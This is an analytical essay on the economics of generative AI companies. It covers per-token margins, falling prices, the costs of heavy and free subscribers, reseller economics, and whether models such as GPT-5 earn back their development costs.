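Ed Zitron, whose newsletter published OpenAI's accounts, has argued the opposite most forcefully. In *Why Everybody Is Losing Money On AI*, he used figures for 2024 and 2025 to argue that generative AI is fundamentally unprofitable. He thinks the cost of inference is rising because reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, use so many tokens. He argues that companies can call inference profitable only by leaving out training, staff and marketing. OpenAI also buys its computing at a discount. The firms that build products on these models lose money too. Cursor, a coding tool, reportedly sent all of its revenue to Anthropic, and the search company Perplexity spent 164% of its 2024 revenue on cloud computing and models.

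Reasoning models use more tokens per task, as Zitron says, but developers who pay per token are charged for the extra ones, so a longer answer raises the seller's revenue along with its costs. The seller absorbs the extra cost only when the customer pays a flat fee or nothing.

The point about omitted costs is also correct, and OpenAI would have lost money in 2025 even without research costs. But that doesn't mean each sale loses money. Zitron's article put OpenAI's 2024 gross margin at 10%, but the audited accounts Zitron later obtained put it at 28%. The claim that no model developer was profitable was true until Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026.

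A better objection is that computing is sold too cheaply. OpenAI's discount doesn't affect the evidence from hosts, which pay market prices for chips. But if cloud companies rent out chips for less than the chips cost to own, every cost estimate in this section is too low. Zitron observes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had not shown that they made a profit on renting them out.

The losses of companies like Cursor suggest a different conclusion from Zitron's. A company that passes all its revenue to Anthropic is paying Anthropic's full prices, so its losses do not show that those prices are too low. They do mean that investors in other companies fund part of the demand for Anthropic's models. If those investors stopped providing money, Anthropic could keep its margin on each token and still lose a lot of sales. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in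 the first nine months of 2026, and Sacra does not say how many of them depend on investors.

### How fast prices are falling

A healthy margin per token is worth little if the price per token collapses. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter. They looked for the cheapest model that could reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question.

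The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

Their "cost" is the price a customer pays, which a company could lower by accepting bigger losses. Nils Lehr made this objection in a comment on the article and expected that adding the losses back would make the curve much flatter. The one available comparison, for OpenAI, points the other way. OpenAI spent less per dollar of revenue in 2025 than in 2024, so its prices plus its losses would have fallen faster than its prices alone.

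Running costs have also dropped, thanks partly to newer chips and better software on the same chips. SemiAnalysis found that engineers improved DeepSeek V4's performance on AMD's chips more than 100-fold in 26 days, although they started from software that barely worked. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity in general grew 2.6-fold.

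Estimates of how fast prices have fallen vary widely with the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Zhu (2026), in the Oxford paper *The Price of Intelligence*, used 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers. When Zhu followed each model's price over time, as statistical agencies do with software, prices fell by only about 10% a year. After adjusting for quality, Zhu found that prices roughly halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

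These results conflict less than they seem to. Roodman and Bye follow a buyer who wants a fixed standard and always switches to the cheapest model that meets it. Zhu's index covers posted prices across the market, regardless of which models are cheapest, and few real customers switch as readily as Epoch AI's hypothetical buyer. Benchmark data is also a weak basis for any of these figures. When Zhu dropped the tests whose questions may have leaked into training data, the models kept almost the same ranking, but the estimated annual price decline changed by about two-thirds.

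### When cheaper tokens bring in more money

OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% and of Luna by 80% in late July 2026, according to 张 (2026), *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*. To keep revenue level, use of Terra would have to rise by 25%, and use of Luna would have to rise to five times its previous level.

Keeping profit level is harder. Suppose serving a model costs 40% of its old price. After a 20% cut, the profit on each token drops from 60% of the old price to 40%, so use has to grow by half to make up for it. After an 80% cut, the price is below cost, so more use can't restore the profit. The Luna cut therefore makes business sense only if Luna had become much cheaper to run, or if OpenAI was willing to give up profit to gain market share. 张 assumes greater efficiency and says it is not yet clear whether use will grow enough. Luna was the third most used model on OpenRouter in mid-August,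 but OpenRouter cautions that token counts don't translate directly into spending. OpenAI's total revenue rose by about half in the third quarter, but nobody outside the company knows how much of that came from cheaper tokens.

Anthropic's prices have fallen much more slowly than the 47% a quarter that Roodman and Bye measured. Price reductions lowered its revenue by $600 million between the second and third quarters, about 3% of what it would otherwise have earned. New customers, more use, moves to more expensive models and other changes added about $6 billion. The most likely reason for the slower fall is that Anthropic's customers don't keep buying the same standard of work. When a better model comes out, many of them move to it and pay a similar price per token for more ability, while the steep price falls are mostly for abilities they no longer buy.

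The Jevons paradox occurs when a resource becomes cheaper to use and total spending on it rises. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* predicts this will happen with AI, because cheap models make it worthwhile to do jobs that nobody would have paid for before, such as reading every paper on a topic. This can happen only while there are enough such jobs.

Agents use far more input tokens than single questions do. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for example by reading a codebase, editing files, running tests and fixing what fails. Each step is a separate request, which normally includes everything that happened before. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to the record. The final record is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has received 2.55 million tokens of input in total. At Sonnet 5.5's price of $2 per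 million, that would cost $5.10. If repeated text costs a quarter as much, as it did at DeepSeek in 2025, the total is about $1.43. The input for a single 2,000-token question would cost less than half a cent.

One person can therefore buy hundreds of times as many tokens by giving a model a task to complete as by asking it a question. In one research project, Anthropic ran about 950 agents for 21 hours and used 210 million tokens, which would cost an outside customer between $840 and $4,200 at Opus 5.5's list prices. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% in September 2026, which means customers from a year earlier were spending around nine times as much.

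That growth is a cost to customers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that start-ups and Fortune 500 companies were turning to Chinese models to control "spiraling AI budgets".

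## Whether monthly subscriptions cover the users they attract

Monthly subscribers don't pay more for heavy use, so the seller bears the cost. Some subscribers use a model hundreds of times as much as others, so whether a plan makes money depends on who buys it.

### One hundred subscribers at $20

Suppose 100 people each pay $20 a month. Eighty of them ask a few questions a week and cost $4 each to serve. Fifteen use the model every working day and cost $20 each. Five run coding agents for hours at a time and cost $150 each. The seller collects $2,000, spends $1,370 and keeps $630, or 31.5% of its revenue. The five heaviest users account for about 55% of the spending.

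Now suppose the heaviest group grows to ten and the lightest falls to 75.

| Monthly cost of one subscriber | Subscribers before | Total cost before | Subscribers after | Total cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 80 | $320 | 75 | $300 |
| $20 | 15 | $300 | 15 | $300 |
| $150 | 5 | $750 | 10 | $1,500 |
| All | 100 | $1,370 | 100 | $2,100 |

The plan loses $100 a month, although its price and number of subscribers have not changed. Subscriber and revenue figures alone would not show the change.

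Heavy users also have the most reason to join and stay. Suppose the seller charges developers 2.5 times its running cost, and that at this rate a light user would spend $10 a month, a daily user $50 and a heavy user $375. A $20 monthly plan would cost the light user $10 more, but save the daily user $30 and the heavy user $355. Insurers call this problem adverse selection: the people who expect to claim the most are the most eager to buy a policy. Many light users subscribe anyway because they want an app and a predictable bill, and the plan's profit comes from them.

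Raising the price may not help. If the seller charges the second group $22 and nobody leaves, the seller makes $100 a month instead of losing $100. But each light user pays $18 more than they cost, so if six of them leave, the plan loses money again.

Usage limits work better on these numbers. If the seller cuts off each heavy user at $50 of computing, the plan keeps 45% of its revenue after computing costs. If half the heavy users then leave, it keeps 55% of a slightly smaller revenue. These calculations leave out the new customers the seller could lose, since heavy users are often the people who recommend a tool to their colleagues.

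### What happened to MoviePass

MoviePass, an American company, sold cinema visits for a flat monthly fee. In August 2017 it cut the fee to $9.95, for which a member could see a film every day. It paid most cinemas the full price of each ticket, about $9 on average, so a member who went twice in a month cost it nearly double the fee.

Americans at the time bought between three and four cinema tickets a year on average. The plan would have been comfortably profitable if average Americans had joined, but someone who sees three films a year has little use for a monthly pass. Membership grew from about 20,000 to more than three million in under a year, and the company was soon using up more than $20 million in cash a month. It hoped to cover the gap with advertising and with what it learned about members' habits.

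In August 2018 MoviePass limited members to three films a month. It said 85% of them already saw no more than that, but a member could still use about $27 worth of tickets, nearly three times the monthly fee. The US Federal Trade Commission later alleged that the company had also secretly blocked heavy users, for instance by invalidating the passwords of 75,000 of its most frequent moviegoers. The service closed in September 2019.

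AI companies start from a better position than MoviePass did. A light user of a chatbot costs a fraction of the monthly fee, whereas a single cinema ticket used up nearly all of MoviePass's fee, so it made significant money only on members who didn't go to the cinema. An AI company can also make its models cheaper to run or send easy questions to a smaller model, while MoviePass had to pay whatever the cinemas charged.

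### How AI plans met their heaviest users

The best-known early loss was on GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's $10-a-month coding assistant. In October 2023 the *Wall Street Journal*, citing a person familiar with the figures, reported that Microsoft had lost an average of more than $20 a month per user in the first months of that year, and that some users cost the company as much as $80 a month.

Copilot's losses in early 2023 came from more than a handful of extreme users. The average user cost more than $30 a month. If nobody cost more than $80, more than a quarter of users must have cost more than their $10 fee, even if all the others used up theirs. Running the model cost too much for the price. Cheaper inference can fix that, and Copilot kept its $10 plan. But in June 2025 GitHub began limiting that plan to 300 requests a month to the more expensive models and charging four cents for each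 extra one.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pro in December 2024 at $200 a month, with almost unlimited use of its best models. A month later its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was losing money on the plan because people used it much more than expected. He gave no figure for the loss. The first people to pay $200 a month for a chatbot are likely to be its heaviest users, so an early loss doesn't mean that the plan lost money later.

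In August 2025, Anthropic responded to heavy users by adding weekly caps to its existing caps on use in each five-hour period. It expected the weekly caps to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. It said that one customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model, presumably valued at the prices developers pay, which are higher than Anthropic's computing costs. If those costs were 40% of developer prices and the customer used $20,000 worth in a month, serving them would have cost $8,000, equal to the monthly fees of 40 subscribers on the same plan.

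Anthropic's prices also favour its heaviest subscribers. According to Sacra, its Pro plan costs $20 a month and its Max plans cost $100 and $200. The Max plans are called 5x and 20x, for how much more use they allow than Pro, so a customer who pays ten times the Pro price can use up to 20 times as much. This makes sense if few people get near the limit, since a generous allowance attracts customers who never use it up.

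Automated use undermines that assumption, because a program can run day and night without stopping to read the answers. In the invented plan, if every subscriber used $150 of computing, the seller would spend $15,000 to earn $2,000. Anthropic offers two tools that make automated use easy. The Agent SDK is a kit for building agents, and the command "claude -p" lets a script run Anthropic's coding agent with nobody at the keyboard.

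Anthropic announced in its documentation that, from June 15, 2026, automated work would draw on a separate monthly credit instead of a subscriber's ordinary limits. Codersera's *Anthropic's June 15 Billing Change* (2026) gives the planned credits as $20, $100 and $200, the same as the price of each plan. Anthropic would have charged automated work at full API rates and cancelled any unused credit at the end of each month, so the flat price would no longer have included a discount on that work.

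The change did not take effect. According to a June 15 notice in Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), the company had paused it, and automated use still counted against subscription limits. An October 7 update adds monthly API credits to the Max, Ultra and Team plans. Subscribers can spend the credits on automated work run through a developer account, but work run while signed in to their plan still draws on its limits. Guides written before June 15, including Codersera's, therefore describe a system that Anthropic never introduced.

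Anthropic didn't explain the pause in either notice. It knows what automated use costs, so the pause is some evidence that it can bear this cost within the existing limits. But it could also have paused for fear of losing programmers to OpenAI, its most direct competitor in coding agents. The added credits may be a gentler way to move automated work to metered accounts, since a subscriber who spends the credit has already set one up. Anthropic's prospectus lists changing usage limits among the reasons a business might hesitate to rely on Claude (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*).

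### Consumers who don't pay

For a consumer service, heavy subscribers may matter less than people who pay nothing. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that free users took 40% to 50% of OpenAI's inference computing in 2025, based on two press figures. OpenAI reportedly spent more than $8 billion on inference that year, with about $4.5 billion going to paying users, which leaves roughly $4 billion for free users.

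A free ChatGPT user cost about $7 in 2025, or 60 cents a month. This assumes an average of 600 million weekly users, a fair guess given that the number rose from roughly 300 million to more than 800 million during the year. Other free products cost far more. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that people made about 330 million videos with Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, at a cost of roughly $250 million. That is about 76 cents a video, more than the average free ChatGPT user cost in a month. The cost estimate depends on an assumption about OpenAI's profit margin.

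OpenAI said in early December 2026 that more than 100 million people paid for ChatGPT, out of about 1.2 billion weekly users. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans* (Kowalski, 2026) points out that this figure includes business plans, while the 50 million OpenAI announced in February counted only consumers. News reports often compared the two figures and concluded that the number had doubled, which leaves out the more than nine million business users who were also paying in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

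On a like-for-like basis, paying users rose by about 70%, from about 59 million to 100 million, and the share of weekly users who pay rose from about 6.6% to 8.3%. These figures are approximate because OpenAI gives each number only as "more than" a round figure. According to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026), the company hasn't said how the 100 million divide between consumers and businesses, or whether they include education accounts.

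If one user in twelve pays, each paying user has to cover the cost of 11 who don't. At 2025 costs, serving those 11 takes about $77 a year. The press figures imply that serving paying customers took about a third of OpenAI's revenue in 2025, so a subscriber at $20 a month leaves about $158 a year after computing costs, about twice what the 11 free users cost. OpenAI also sells a cheaper plan called Go, at $8 a month in the United States. If serving a Go subscriber also took a third of the fee, about $63 a year would be left, which is less than the $77 needed. New paying users are therefore worth much less to OpenAI if most of them choose Go, and OpenAI hasn't published the split between plans.

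This calculation includes only computing costs, and it counts every subscriber as a result of free access, even those who would have paid anyway. It also uses last year's costs. Since then, the cost per message may have fallen, while the cost per user may have risen as free users send longer requests.

### Advertising to the rest

OpenAI began testing advertisements on the free service and on Go in 2026. Advertising partly solves the flat-price problem, because longer conversations give OpenAI more chances to show advertisements. Profit then depends on whether an advertisement earns more than the answers around it cost.

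OpenAI's advertising revenue is still small. Sacra put it at $1 billion a year in August 2026, which is about a quarter of what free users cost the company in 2025 and about a dollar per free user per year. Covering the 2025 cost would take about $7 per free user. Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram, earned about $50 for each daily user in 2024, nearly all of it from advertising, so $7 isn't an absurd target. But Meta spent more than a decade building its advertising system, and its users scroll past many posts in the time ChatGPT's users read one answer.

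In January 2026 Sevilla and colleagues estimated that advertising could bring OpenAI between $2 billion and $15 billion a year without any growth in users. The low end would not have covered the cost of free users in 2025, while the high end would have covered it almost four times over. They made the estimate before OpenAI had much experience selling advertisements.

Anthropic has chosen not to sell advertising. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no advertising tier or sponsored answers in its prospectus, and Sacra notes that Anthropic bought a Super Bowl commercial to promise that Claude would stay free of ads. The promise is cheaper for Anthropic to keep than it would be for OpenAI, since consumers provide a smaller share of its income. But without ads, Anthropic has only subscriptions to pay for the free use it offers.

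### What businesses pay

Businesses increasingly pay for seats and usage separately. A company that signs up for Claude Enterprise online pays $20 a month for each employee, with a minimum of 20 seats and annual billing, plus API rates for their usage. The seat fee covers access, security controls and administration. Because the customer pays for all usage, Anthropic doesn't lose money on heavy users. Smaller organisations can instead buy a Team plan, which works like a consumer subscription, with standard seats from $20 and premium seats from $100.

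In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic earned $26.3 billion (79% of its revenue) from usage-based sales and $6.9 billion (21%) from subscriptions, according to its unaudited filing. Subscriptions have kept pace with the rest of the business. They brought in about $3.3 billion in the first half, or 20% of revenue, which leaves about $3.6 billion for the third quarter alone.

Businesses can subscribe through a Team plan and hobbyists can pay by the token, so the split between usage and subscriptions doesn't match the split between businesses and consumers. The figures by customer size show more clearly who pays.

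| Anthropic's customers, year to September 30, 2026 | Number | Revenue | Average per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those bringing in $100,000 or more | about 11,900 | $26.1 billion | about $2.2 million |
| All others | about 40 million | about $9.2 billion | about $230 |

The average of $230 a year is $19 a month, close to the price of a Pro plan. Since many of these customers joined during the year, they must have paid more than $19 a month on average while they were customers. Revenue from large customers has also become less concentrated. The five largest brought in 25% of revenue over the nine months but 21% in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half.

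People who use Claude Enterprise for something other than coding spend much less than programmers, averaging under $75 a month according to Rijo's report on the filing. That is still far more than a $20 subscription, and these users probably would not have reached the limits of a consumer plan. If so, metered pricing earns Anthropic more even from its moderate users.

Buyers object to metering. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) relays a consultant's story that one client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. The story is hard to believe as told, because Anthropic's five largest customers averaged about $185 million a month each over the first nine months of 2026, and this client would have spent nearly three times as much by mistake. The worry behind the story is more credible. Matt Rogers, who runs the household-appliance company Mill,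 told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models is "existential".

Customers who pay by usage can also cut their spending overnight. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion in contracted revenue that it had yet to earn, less than it took in during the third quarter.

In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, expects Anthropic to drop subscriptions altogether, moving to usage pricing and eventually to a price per completed task. His reasoning fits large customers, some of whom have already had alarming bills. It fits consumers less well, because flat plans profit from light users, who would pay less under metering. A flat fee with firm limits suits a seller better than Rolfes allows, and in 2026 Anthropic added credits to its subscriptions rather than starting to phase them out.

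### Selling another company's model at a fixed price

Many companies build products on models they don't own. They pay API prices by the token but often charge their customers a flat fee, which puts them in much the same position as MoviePass.

Under the invented plan, a company reselling another company's model would do much worse than the model's developer. The developer spent $1,370 serving the first 100 subscribers and collected $2,000, keeping 31 cents of each dollar of revenue. If API prices are 2.5 times running cost, a reseller with the same subscribers would pay the developer $3,425 and lose 71 cents on each dollar of revenue. Even a reseller with no heavy users would barely make money, since it would pay $10 for each light user and $50 for each daily one. Microsoft had an easier position with Copilot because it ran OpenAI's model on its own servers.

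A reseller can limit the cost of each subscriber by capping the dollar value of their model use instead of the number of requests, as Cursor did. Its $20 plan originally included 500 fast requests a month, regardless of length. As models began to work through longer tasks, a hard request could cost ten times as much as a simple one, so the request limit no longer capped Cursor's costs. In June 2025 Cursor replaced the 500 requests with $20 of model use at API prices. Customers who had expected the old terms ran up extra charges, and in early July the company apologised and offered refunds.

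After that change, a heavy user could no longer cost Cursor much more than $20 without paying extra. Cursor also gave up most of its profit on anyone who used the full allowance, because $20 of model use at API prices costs it $20 unless the supplier gives a discount. Its remaining profit had to come from subscribers who used less than they paid for, and from cheaper models.

Cursor has built some models of its own. Its Composer 2.5 is based on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, according to Sacra. Cursor no longer pays Anthropic's markup on tasks it sends to Composer. Building on an open-weight model is the main way a reseller can earn a margin like a developer's without paying to train a large model from scratch.

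Resellers also face competition from their suppliers. Anthropic includes its own coding agent, Claude Code, in subscriptions that cost $20 to $200 a month. It can make money on a $200 subscriber whose use costs it $150 in computing, while a reseller would pay $375 for the same tokens. Some resellers respond by changing suppliers. Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic released a product for lawyers, Sacra reports.

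### Which figures measure the cost of a customer

Few of the figures that people quote in this argument give both the revenue and the cost of one subscriber.

| Figure | Kind of figure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot lost over $20 a month per user, early 2023 | Press report, one unnamed person | Anything more recent |
| ChatGPT Pro lost money, January 2025 | Statement by OpenAI's chief executive | The size of the loss |
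| OpenAI spent $4.5 billion serving paying users, 2025 | Press report | The split between subscribers and developers |
| OpenAI spent about $4 billion serving free users, 2025 | Estimate by subtraction | What free users later brought in |
| Anthropic earned $6.9 billion from subscriptions, January to September 2026 | Filed, unaudited | The cost of serving subscribers |
| Office users of Claude Enterprise average under $75 a month | Filed | The cost of serving them |
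| Advertising could bring OpenAI $2 billion to $15 billion a year | Estimate, January 2026 | Actual sales |
| Anthropic's gross margin is 44% | Analyst's estimate from before the filing | Any cost data from the company |

Only the Copilot figure gives both the price and the cost of one subscriber, and it is almost four years old. The next most useful figure is OpenAI's reported $4.5 billion cost of serving paying users, which can be compared with revenue but covers developers as well as subscribers. Together with the $4 billion for free users, it comes to $1 billion more than the cost of revenue in OpenAI's audited accounts, so either the press figures are too high or OpenAI records some of the cost of free use elsewhere.

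The 44% gross margin is Rolfes's estimate, based on what he could find before Anthropic published its accounts. It is probably too low for the first nine months of 2026, when Anthropic kept 43% of its revenue even after paying for all its computing, including training. The estimate also covers the whole company, not just subscribers.

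## Whether a model earns back what it cost to develop

A company can make money on every token and every subscriber and still lose money overall if rivals overtake each of its models before that model has earned back its development cost. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, both argue that each of their models does earn back its cost, and that their companies lose money only because they are already building more expensive successors.

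### The argument and its premises

Amodei gave a worked example in a July 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, transcribed by The Singju Post, and stressed that its numbers were invented and did not describe Anthropic. A company spends $100 million on training a model in 2023. In 2024 the model brings in $200 million, but the company spends $1 billion on a successor and loses $800 million. In 2025 the successor brings in $2 billion, but the company spends $10 billion on a third model and loses $8 billion. Each of the first two models brings in twice what it cost to train, but the annual loss grows tenfold from 2024 to 2025. Amodei also discussed the idea on the podcast Cheeky Pint, in a segment that the episode guide lists as "AI models as standalone P&Ls" (profit-and-loss accounts).

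According to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025), Altman told reporters in August 2025 that OpenAI was already profitable on inference and said, "If we didn't pay for training, we'd be a very profitable company."

The argument has four premises:

1. Customers pay more to use a finished model than the company spends on running it.
2. Before the model becomes obsolete, this gross profit adds up to more than the model cost to develop.
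3. The company's loss comes from spending far more on the next model than it spent on the current one.
4. If the company slowed or stopped that spending, it would keep its customers and start to show a profit.

Anthropic's filing and the prices of independent hosts support the premise about running costs. The premise about the cause of the loss was wrong for OpenAI in 2025, because its costs other than research exceeded its revenue by $1.7 billion, or 13% of revenue. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, may have been more careful than Altman. In a journalist's account discussed by two Hacker News users, twoodfin and 827a, Altman made the claim and asked Lightcap to confirm it, and Lightcap replied that they were "pretty close". The account is second-hand, but it fits the size of the shortfall.

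Amodei's 2025 example also overstates the model's profit, because it leaves out running costs. If serving customers had cost half of the $200 million in revenue, the first model would only have broken even. In February 2026 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an example that included these costs, in which a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run, and brings in $4 billion. It makes a $2 billion profit over its life. Meanwhile the company spends $10 billion on the next model and loses $7 billion for the year.

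### When the model pays and when the company pays

Suppose a model costs *C* to develop and earns a gross profit of *m* × *C* over its life. The next model costs *g* × *C*, and the company pays for it while the current one is on sale. The current model earns back its cost if *m* is greater than 1, but the company makes money only if *m* exceeds *g* by enough to cover marketing and administration.

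The table takes a model that cost $100 million and earns twice that (*m* = 2), and varies only the cost of its successor.

| Growth in cost (*g*) | Gross profit from current model | Cost of next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $200 million | $1,000 million | −$800 million |
| 2 | $200 million | $200 million | 0 |
| 1 | $200 million | $100 million | +$100 million |

The same model is equally successful in every row. Amodei correctly argues that a loss like the one in the top row doesn't show whether the models make money.

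But investors in the top row face a risk that the formula doesn't show. By the time the company has built three models, it has spent $11.1 billion, and the first two have returned $2.2 billion. The third must return 89% of its $10 billion cost for the company to recover its total spending. With *g* at 2, the third model would need to return only 25% of its cost, and with *g* at 1 the company would already be ahead. The faster costs grow, the less a record of profitable models protects investors, because a larger share of the spending is on the newest model, which hasn't earned anything yet.

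### Epoch AI's test on GPT-5

Sevilla and colleagues tried to measure *m* for GPT-5, which OpenAI released on August 7, 2025 and replaced with GPT-5.2 on December 11. OpenAI doesn't publish results by model, so they counted everything it sold in those four months, including older models such as GPT-4o.

They estimated revenue at about $6 billion, assuming it grew steadily from just over $1 billion a month in July to about $1.7 billion in December. To estimate the cost of inference, they started from a reported margin of 33% for the whole year, which implies that OpenAI spent $8.8 billion running its models. They assigned a share of that to GPT-5's four months in proportion to revenue and added some other computing costs, for a total of a little over $4 billion. That leaves a gross profit of about $2 billion, or a margin of about 30%, with a range of 25% to 45%.

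They estimated another $1 billion for staff who keep the service running, $0.5 billion for marketing and $0.2 billion for administration. On those figures, OpenAI roughly broke even over the period before counting research costs. They left out the roughly 20% of revenue that OpenAI reportedly owed Microsoft, another $1.2 billion, because they regarded it as a division of profit between two companies and not a cost of AI.

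To estimate development costs, they put OpenAI's research spending for 2025 at $15 billion, including $8.3 billion for computing and $4.6 billion for staff. They counted only the period between April 16, when OpenAI released its earlier reasoning model o3, and GPT-5's launch. Because research spending was growing quickly, they assigned about 35% of the year's total, or $5 billion, to those months.

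GPT-5's gross profit of $2 billion on a development cost of $5 billion gives an *m* of 0.4. At the top of the study's margin range, gross profit would be $2.7 billion and *m* would still be only 0.54. The original version of the study, from January 2026, put gross profit at about $3 billion. The March version raised the estimate of inference costs, but gross profit was well below development cost in both versions.

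OpenAI's audited accounts leaked three months after that revision. They show a 2025 gross margin of 43%, near the top of the range, which would raise GPT-5's gross profit to about $2.6 billion. But they also show research spending of $19.2 billion, and 35% of that is $6.7 billion. The earlier estimates of gross profit and research spending were too low by a similar proportion, so *m* stays at about 0.4. If OpenAI recorded some of its free users' computing outside the cost of revenue, the lower margin of 33% is fairer and *m* drops to 0.3.

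### Which research to count

The choice of four months is the weakest part of the study. OpenAI had worked on GPT-5 for much longer, and its earlier reasoning models probably contributed to it, which would make the true cost higher than $5 billion. But some of the research between April and August was for later models. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge both problems. On their figures, GPT-5 earned back its cost only if it accounted for no more than 40% of OpenAI's research in those months.

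The study's two periods are about equally long, so it in effect compares four months of OpenAI's research spending with gross profit in the following four months. For all of 2025, gross profit was about 0.29 times research spending, by the study's own figures. Revenue that triples each year grows about 1.4-fold in four months, and 0.29 × 1.4 is roughly 0.4. The result for GPT-5 is therefore close to what the company's annual figures give after allowing for a four-month delay.

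The models look better if we assume a longer delay between research and the money it earns. Amodei's example assumes that one year's research earns its money in the next year. On that assumption, OpenAI's 2024 research, which cost about $7.7 billion according to the audited accounts, produced all of the $5.6 billion gross profit of 2025. That makes *m* about 0.7, much better than 0.4 but still below 1. According to the same accounts, *g* was about 2.5, so OpenAI failed both tests.

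Research outlives the model it was done for, as the companies' defenders often point out, so part of its cost can be assigned to the next model. But each model should then also be assigned part of the cost of its predecessor's research. If half of the research spending in any four months belongs to the next model, $2.5 billion of GPT-5's $5 billion would move to its successor. Research spending was growing about 2.3-fold a year, so it would have been about $3.8 billion in the previous four months, and $1.9 billion of that would be added to GPT-5's cost. GPT-5's research cost would therefore fall only to $4.4 billion, and *m* would rise from 0.4 to 0.45.

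Carry-over helps more if research makes every later model cheaper to train or run, or if customers who arrive for one model stay for the next. Sevilla and colleagues make the second point, arguing that a model that loses money can still attract customers and investors, and that its successor may earn far more. I think this is the best defence of OpenAI's spending, though it differs from Altman's.

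 It asks investors to trust a forecast about future models, where Altman's claim was about models already on sale.

### How long a model stays competitive

GPT-5 earned roughly $0.5 billion of gross profit a month. At that rate it would have needed about ten months to cover $5 billion, but it had four, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three. Fortune (2025) reports that Altman responded by declaring a "code red", which moved staff onto improving ChatGPT and delayed the company's advertising plans.

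Sevilla and colleagues also ran the numbers with GPT-5.2 counted as part of the same model. By early March 2026 the combined family had earned about $4 billion in gross profit, against a development cost of more than $7 billion, and they thought it might break even with three more months of sales. However, they treated GPT-5.2 as a new model because it had more recent training data and reportedly a new architecture. When a company releases only small updates, each version is soon replaced, but the expensive underlying model stays in use longer.

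Some older models keep their users. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) describes how OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, then brought the old model back after a strong backlash. Altman also told reporters that models had "already saturated the chat use case". If so, a consumer chatbot could run on the same model for years. A subscriber who prefers GPT-4o pays the same monthly fee as one who uses the latest model, so the company would keep that income without paying to develop a replacement.

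Amodei told Kantrowitz that perhaps 1% of consumers would care if a chatbot's biochemistry improved from undergraduate to graduate level, while a drug company might pay ten times as much for it. The customers who pay most for a better model also have the most reason to leave when a rival releases one. Sacra finds that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out.

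In 2026 the leading models did not last noticeably longer. OpenAI cut prices on GPT-5.6 in late July, less than eight months after it released GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 5 was among the ten most used models on OpenRouter in mid-August, and by late October Anthropic was describing Opus 5.5 in its filing. Falling prices also mean that a model has to earn most of its money early. If a model had to match the 66% quarterly price fall that Roodman and Bye measured for new abilities, and its use stayed constant, it would earn about two-thirds of its lifetime revenue in its first three months. Use normally grows as prices fall, so the real share is probably lower.

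Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth dropped from 144% to 47% in the third quarter. Mowshowitz links the slowdown to users disliking Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 while a rival model from OpenAI impressed them. Customers did not leave in large numbers, however. Falling behind for a few months seems to slow a company's growth before it reduces existing revenue.

### Whether a company could stop and keep its customers

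Amodei told Kantrowitz that a company would probably have a viable business with its existing models if models stopped getting better, or if it stopped investing in the next one. But if only one company stopped investing, its rivals would release better models and overtake it, which they could not do if progress stopped everywhere.

Kantrowitz objected that customers could switch to an open-weight model once it caught up. Amodei replied that it makes little difference whether a rival's model is open, since somebody still has to pay to run it, and that he only asks whether it is better. But a company that has stopped developing new models will eventually face an equally good open-weight model priced close to its running cost. This can happen quickly, as 26 hosts were selling GLM 5.3 Flash within weeks of its release.

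By February 2026 Amodei was saying that a company can't just serve its current models, because "you'll fall behind" and lose demand. Patel said that a company that stopped training would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins.

How much a company would earn after it stopped developing new models depends on how fast its gross profit shrinks. If gross profit starts at $100 million a month and shrinks by 20% a month, the company collects $500 million in total. If it shrinks by 5% a month, the total is $2 billion. No leading developer has stopped, so nobody has measured the rate. A company that stopped would still owe any computing payments it had promised.

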